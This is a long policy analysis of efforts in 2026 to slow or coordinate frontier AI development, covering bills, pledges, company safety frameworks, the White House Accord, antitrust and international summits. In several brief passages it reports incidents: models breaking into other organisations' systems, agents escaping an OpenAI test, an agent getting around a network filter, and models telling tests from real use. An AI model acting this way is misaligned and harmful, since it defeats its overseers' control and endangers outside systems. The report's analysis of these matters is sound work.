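Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill in September 2026 that would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or using superintelligence. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had established safety rules and a system for reviewing models. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

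The sponsors point out that AI companies have said they would stop if their technology became too hard to control. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then broke into other organisations' systems, and in the sponsors' view none of the companies took meaningful steps to keep its word. Some employees agree with the sponsors, though two examples can't show what most of their colleagues think. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An OpenAI safety researcher also supported the bill.

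How the bill defines superintelligence could decide whether companies have to withdraw their best models or only refrain from building better ones. The definition in the sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain". If he is right, the ban might cover products now on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition, in which the system must exceed human performance across most domains.

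Amodei argues against stopping or pausing because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can make AI safe. The danger from rivals is the most serious objection to Sanders and Casar's bill, because an American law cannot bind a Chinese company. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. That answers the objection in principle, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not other countries agreed.

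Mowshowitz thinks people exaggerate this problem. He argues that the American lead is large enough to allow more caution, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Amodei accepts a milder version of this argument, since he supports pacing and relies on chip controls to protect the lead. They disagree about how much delay the lead can cover, which depends on facts about Chinese progress that neither essay establishes.

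In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence. The Democrats' victories in November have made some kind of safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Democratic leaders don't all want the same law. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, for instance, told Amodei that his September plan didn't go "nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI, along with criminal penalties.

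### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied "Go ahead" to Amodei's call for a slower pace on 13 September. In his post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and so don't need anyone's permission to slow down. He thinks they have good commercial reasons to do it, since they could face enormous claims for damages after a serious cyberattack and customers prefer reliable products. If they still insist on legislation, Sacks concludes, they must want something else from it.

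He suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column on the same conservative site, Townhall, explains how this could work. An audit costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million. The column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years. It also criticizes METR, the likely evaluator, for having ties to Anthropic's investors.

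Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most start-ups but not a challenger that was catching up. The column names Meta as the company with the most to lose. It also objects that the September essay ignored product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so costs large companies more. In November Amodei explicitly defended liability, but as an addition to regulation. Courts award damages only after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

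Sacks's advice to Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily works only if they have no close competitors. Amodei thinks that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that slowed down alone would soon lose its lead, and its rivals would set the pace. Sacks also tells the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is to "agree not to build it", and dismisses their worries about competition law. But competition authorities investigate the sort of agreement he suggests, in which two dominant companies hold back a product. Each could instead slow down independently and hope that the other did too.

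Suspicion of capture extends beyond opponents of regulation. Westover and Sheffield, who think Amodei's plan is too weak, use the same term. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and for that reason doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown.

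Capture is therefore a better argument about how to write a law than about whether to have one. For example, a law could let a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies. Anthropic's October draft allowed companies to pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason not to be too strict.

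### Shared demands and remaining disputes

Everyone who proposed these programmes, except Sacks, wants outsiders to examine the most capable models and people to remain in control. Amodei and Altman have promised evaluators access, while Sanders and Casar would have a federal agency examine the models. Sacks also supports a slower pace if the companies choose it themselves, but he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

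| | Should anyone build superintelligence? | Who should decide? | What about China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, if developers can make it safe | Government, under a new law | Chip controls, with cooperation on safety |
| Altman and Brockman | Yes, within limits that can rise | Developers through shared standards, and eventually society | No separate plan |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Congress and a new agency | International agreements and export controls |
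| Sacks | That is up to the developers | Companies, customers and courts | Very unlikely to join an agreement |

Amodei and the two OpenAI executives are closer to supporters of a ban than they appear in the table. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would allow development to resume once scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. All of these positions are conditional, but the executives' essays leave a company to judge whether its own condition has been met, while the statement leaves that judgment to scientists and the public. Only the Sanders and Casar bill makes the prohibition permanent.

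It is harder to tell how much of the remaining dispute is about safety and how much is about rivals. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, a question that comes from the writer Scott Alexander. If Amodei would, he and many supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether others would stop, and better ways to verify an agreement could help them agree. If he would not, verification would not be enough, because he would still want to build what they want to prohibit.

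## Have AI companies coordinated?

AI companies have signed several joint pledges since 2023, and two of them have tested each other's models, but there is little sign that they have slowed down together. The delays in 2026 were mostly decisions by single companies after accidents with their own models, and competitors kept releasing new models in the same weeks.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

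In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models, work towards sharing information, and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the promises were not binding and applied only to future models more capable than those already available. Eight more companies signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined later.

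After signing their commitments to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* describes as a non-profit for discussion and action on AI safety. The Forum gave the rivals a regular place to meet but no power to regulate one another.

The companies' record a year later was mixed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* summarises a check by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and research into risks to society. Companies had done less to tell the public what their models could do, or to give outsiders a way to report problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average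 was about half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this would also score zero, so the study measures openness better than conduct.

It is also unclear how much of this progress the pledge caused, as FedScoop points out, since companies have their own reasons to test products. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to Biden, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. That doesn't break the pledge, but it gives rivals little reason to count on them.

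In May 2024, 16 companies went further by making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish an account of how it measures the risks of its frontier models. In the extreme case, according to Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary at the time, they would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", though each company could decide for itself how much mitigation was sufficient.

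### What the safety frameworks share

Most of the leading Western developers now have a published safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities would make the company take extra precautions. The evaluator METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found much the same core in most of them:

- thresholds, such as a model giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon
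- tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold
- stronger protection against theft and misuse once it has
- conditions under which the company would stop deploying the model or developing it further

METR helped develop the idea of such policies, so it has some reason to emphasize what they have in common. The thresholds and tests still differ between companies, so two developers can follow their own frameworks faithfully and treat the same model differently. Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, is not among the twelve.

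The Seoul commitments do not fully explain the resemblance, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the summit. Imitation probably explains part of it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

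Companies adjusting to one another without any agreement would be a weak kind of coordination. The evidence that this has happened is mostly the word of a chief executive who benefits if people believe it, though it is plausible for practices that require little of a company, such as publishing a framework. It is harder to know whether a company will follow its framework when that means falling behind competitors.

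### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

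The pace-or-race example shows why a company might do this. A developer that paces while its rival races gets 0, instead of the 2 it would have got by racing too. The old promise committed Anthropic to accepting the 0. Now suppose a company has such a large lead that it would still get 2 if it paused while its rival raced. Pausing is then no worse than racing if the rival races, and better if the rival paces too (4 instead of 3). The revised policy keeps the pause for cases like this one, where the company gives up little by pausing.

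But the old promise may also have influenced the rival. In the Stag Hunt, if B is certain that A will pause, B does best by pausing too, earning 4 points instead of 3. Once A makes its pause conditional, B has to guess what A will do, and it will race if it puts the chance of A pausing below two-thirds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the promise doesn't help, because B gets 5 points by racing alone and A gets none. So the revision was sensible if the market had become a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a mistake if a dependable promise could still have persuaded others to pause.

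*The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the title of the newsletter Transformer's article on the change, proved too sweeping given what happened later in the year, but the new condition is hard to meet. If Amodei is right about how close together the leading American developers are, few companies will ever have a lead that they consider significant. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. OpenAI has hedged too, with a framework that since April 2025 has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company makes its safeguards depend on what the others do, one careless developer can lead all of them to relax their rules.

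Another objection is that the calculation counts only the companies' payoffs. A model too dangerous to train without better safeguards does not become safer because a competitor is training one too. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the public gains nothing if the most careful developer drops out and others carry on. That reply is good if most of the danger comes from the least careful company, but poor if each additional model adds its own chance of an accident, and the incidents of 2026 involved models from several companies, including Anthropic.

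### Testing each other's models

In a more concrete case of cooperation, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models in 2025, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. Neither result flattered the company under test, so the exercise was more than public relations, but it was a single round of tests with no obligation to repeat it.

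In September 2026, the press reported a proposed arrangement that was more formal. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement that would let each company probe the other's commercial models through the same kind of connection that paying developers use, without keeping the data. It is unclear how close they came to a deal. The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places the idea in "the recent past", before the worst of the year's incidents, whereas Mint describes continuing negotiations. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautions that nobody had presented it as a finished agreement.

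Even a finished agreement on these terms would not have covered the year's best-known failure, the escape of agents during OpenAI's test in July. About 95% of those agents were running an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic could not have tested that model because OpenAI did not sell it.

Embedded evaluators could have examined it, since their access extends to training and internal use. On the same day that Amodei promised such access, Altman promised to match Anthropic, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). This is closer to coordination than most of the joint pledges, because one company took on a burdensome obligation in direct response to another. Amodei reports that evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz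 complains that companies have not yet provided all the access they promised, which is a reason to wait for the evaluators' own account.

### A standards body of their own

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

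According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies are modeling the authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. They first wanted federal oversight, but now plan to proceed without it because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

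That differs greatly from the model. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator supervises it. Without compulsory membership or a regulator's supervision, the new authority would resemble the chemical industry's weaker programme more than the nuclear operators' body that Askell and colleagues admired. Expulsion might still hurt a company if insurers or large customers insisted on certification, but nobody has announced such a requirement.

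Competitors of the leading laboratories worry about regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that the laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Giving smaller developers votes in the authority would reduce this risk to them.

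### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The table shows the accord's four layers of control, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), beside the dates that the companies accepted at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The dates come from the White House's account, as reported by CNA (2026).

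| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
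| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, and its wording is cautious even for a voluntary text. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that the US government negotiates when foreign investment threatens national security. By law, those agreements must be effective and verifiable, and officials must be able to monitor and enforce them. The article, whose author worked on such agreements, notes that the Accord says only what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The Accord uses the firmer word "will" for the companies' promise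 to meet regularly to establish standards. This criticism is a little too severe, because the Accord also says that the companies "are committed to" the controls and audits, though it sets no penalty for breaking that commitment either.

Critics also doubt that the Accord changes much. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already operates all four layers, and that the Accord's terms are weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded that month. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) claims only that companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps. AI Central also sees a risk of regulatory capture, because the Accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law, and six companies would then have written rules that they already meet. Zuckerberg was more positive, writing that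 multiple layers of audit should give people more confidence in the technology.

The December dates are an improvement because outsiders will be able to ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor and who it is, which is more than anyone could check in September. Some of the language is still weak, since the companies only "will aim" to have their board committees meet on time. The larger problem is that each company can set its own minimum standards and choose its own auditor, so it could meet all the deadlines with an undemanding one.

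Two other texts from late 2026 had different signatories. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and France's Mistral, joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles say that developers and deployers "should" share responsibility for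 foreseeable harms, and are not meant to shape regulation.

### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research cover such a deal only in part. A company can legally slow down alone as much as it likes, but in the pace-or-race example it earns nothing by doing so unless the others agree to slow down too.

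On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI company employees. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, but they do not object to companies slowing down individually.

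The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and a few approving posts are weak evidence of one. The defendants also kept releasing models that month, which will hurt the plaintiffs' case. But the case is continuing, and in November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

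Companies have sent mixed messages about whether they need protection. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same about the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks seem to concern safety measures, not a general slowdown. Yet Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

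Competition officials from both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden. He thinks companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work anyway. The standfirst of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) goes further, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

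History gives them some support. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the antitrust experts consulted wanted Congress to write an exemption. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that its ban on members competing on price protected the public from shoddy work. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so they may not represent the profession, though they came from across the political spectrum.

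Most of the panel preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. In 2014 those agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department, announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law. Similar guidance could cover a newly discovered way to make a model misbehave, or a warning that agents have escaped from a test. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It has reportedly become part of the annual defence bill.

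Neither measure would protect an agreement about the speed of AI development. As Mondaq explains, competitors must not agree on matters such as release dates and investment in training, and agency guidance cannot stop private customers from suing. The critics are right that an exemption broad enough to cover agreements on speed would also protect an ordinary cartel, unless someone outside the industry decided when slowing down was justified. A legal limit on the speed of development avoids most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

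### Who slowed down in 2026

OpenAI made the most visible pauses. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

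Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a several-week pause in riskier kinds of training over the summer. The table compares what developers are known to have held back in August and September with what they released.

| Developer | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of training | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
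| Google | No safety pause known | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) and Gemini 4 Argon (30 September, with restricted access) |
| Meta | A Muse model, over safety and security concerns | Muse Glimmer (10 August) |
| xAI | No safety pause known | Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| DeepSeek | No safety pause known | An experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
| Xiaomi | No safety pause known | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) |

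The pauses look more like product recalls than coordination. OpenAI stopped when its own agents misbehaved and resumed when it thought it had fixed the problem. It began releasing its flagship to customers six days after restarting the largest training run. Anthropic released two models in the same month that Amodei called for a slower pace. The Chinese developers did not wait either. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that Xiaomi had scaled up the kind of training OpenAI had just interrupted. Xiaomi's model was still well behind the best American ones, so OpenAI kept its lead over China despite the pause, and Google was a more immediate threat to it than Xiaomi was.

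Outsiders can confirm that a company released a model late, but they mostly have to take its word about whether and why it paused training. Sacks suggests that fear of lawsuits is reason enough to slow down, and that fear would explain a pause after a cyberattack just as well as concern for humanity would.

Anthropic's delay in November is different because Amodei presents it as a first step towards rules for everyone. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved the release to January, and began its own 14-day version of the waiting period. Nine months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause alone. The delay may fit the revised policy, since Anthropic was arguably the leader by then. It also suggests that a company's written pledge is a poor guide to what it will do, since it may do more or less than it promised. For the delay to lead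 to coordination, another developer would have to adopt a similar wait because Anthropic did, and let its own embedded evaluators confirm it.

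## Have governments coordinated?

Governments have worked together much more on studying the dangers of AI than on limiting them. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, jointly warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments have since set up a network of testing institutes and a United Nations panel, and started a shared scientific report. But outside the European Union, they have no binding agreement on what companies may train or release. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but it was still not working shortly before their leaders met in Shenzhen that November.

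### Four summits

Since 2023, governments have met at four large AI summits. The table shows who signed each summit's main text and what that text included about severe risk.

| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
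| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | No warning of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | No warning of catastrophe |

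The warnings grew more precise between Bletchley and Seoul and then disappeared. The Bletchley signatories used the strongest language but promised only to study the risks and cooperate on policy. In Seoul, ministers described particular dangers, such as a model that deceives people or copies itself without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds at which such dangers would become severe unless developers took precautions. China attended but did not sign, so only one of the two leading AI powers supported the more precise text.

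The thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement. France had broadened the agenda to include jobs, investment and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

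Both countries signed again in New Delhi. The declaration there was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits through skills, access to computing power and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, still rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

More governments sign these texts than in 2023, but the commitments on severe risk are weaker. One reason is the change of US administration in January 2025. Another is that most of the newer signatories have no frontier developer, so they have more cause to fear missing out on AI than to argue about how to restrain it.

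The declarations are a poor guide to how worried governments are now, because all four predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, more than 20 countries signed a joint letter on AI, and the British prime minister called for a global pact. In November, six governments joined the Paris call on testing and early warnings. But a pact without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most frontier developers work.

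### Testing models together

The summits' most practical result is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, but China is not a member.

The institutes have run several joint exercises, mainly to find out whether different teams testing the same model get comparable results. The first used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released. For the second, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. In the third, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of private data, help with fraud, and hacking ability.

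This meets the third and fourth tests for coordination, since the institutes changed their methods to match one another's and published the results. But the coordination is very limited, because the institutes tested models that anyone could already download, and the network can't delay a release or demand access to an unreleased model.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain and the United States had already dropped it from the names of their own institutes. The new name was probably easier for the Trump administration to accept. Changing it may have been a reasonable concession to keep the United States in the network, as long as the tests themselves don't change.

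### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but the writers decided what to include. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies.

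Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Without line-by-line approval, Bengio's team can write faster and more frankly, but a country can nominate an adviser without endorsing the conclusions. The United States did not formally back the 2026 edition.

The writers consider several findings well supported. AI abilities are improving quickly but unevenly, and criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

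Experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how AI will affect jobs. According to the February report, AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, though these were improving. The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. OpenAI regained control of its agents, so the attack does not refute that judgment, but it shows how quickly an annual report can become outdated. To keep up, the team has published shorter updates between editions.

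### The United Nations bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve for three years and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

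The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but every UN member, including many countries without an AI safety institute, had a say in creating the panel. Its findings may therefore carry more weight where people see AI safety as a Western concern. The panel has no power over companies, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

The Security Council can deal with military matters and make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it on AI's risks on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

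### Similar rules without an agreement

Countries have also begun to write similar rules separately. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control.

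The article also finds similar thresholds in South Korea's rules, a framework from a Chinese standards committee and a draft bill in the US House, which all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations. Several governments favour tests before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model. Rules on reporting serious incidents are spreading too, and New York's new law requires reports within about 72 hours.

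The rules are similar, but they differ greatly in legal force. South Korea has passed a law, the Chinese text is a framework, and the House bill was only a discussion draft. The similarity also doesn't amount to coordination, since no country promised to adopt its rule because another did. Similar rules would still make an agreement easier to write, because governments that already use the same threshold and the same definition of an incident would have less to negotiate.

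EU governments have coordinated the most. The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states and puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those states already share a legislature and a court, which the United States and China do not.

### The United States and China before Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and made no concrete decisions, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports.

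In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* describes this more broadly, as an agreement to limit AI in the systems that control those weapons, but the leaders referred only to the decision. A person could keep control of that decision and still base it on an AI system's false report of incoming missiles.

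The understanding was easy to reach because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other does. It is therefore believable without inspections, but it also required neither side to give anything up.

Official talks then stopped for about two years. Unofficial meetings of scholars and former officials continued, including a long-running series between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the meetings continued because both countries want to avoid an unintended escalation, not because they trust each other. Participants can test ideas before their governments have taken positions, but nothing they agree on is binding.

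The official dialogue resumed with Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when both presidents agreed to establish regular talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). He wanted to keep advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described a much vaguer purpose, that AI should contribute to human progress.

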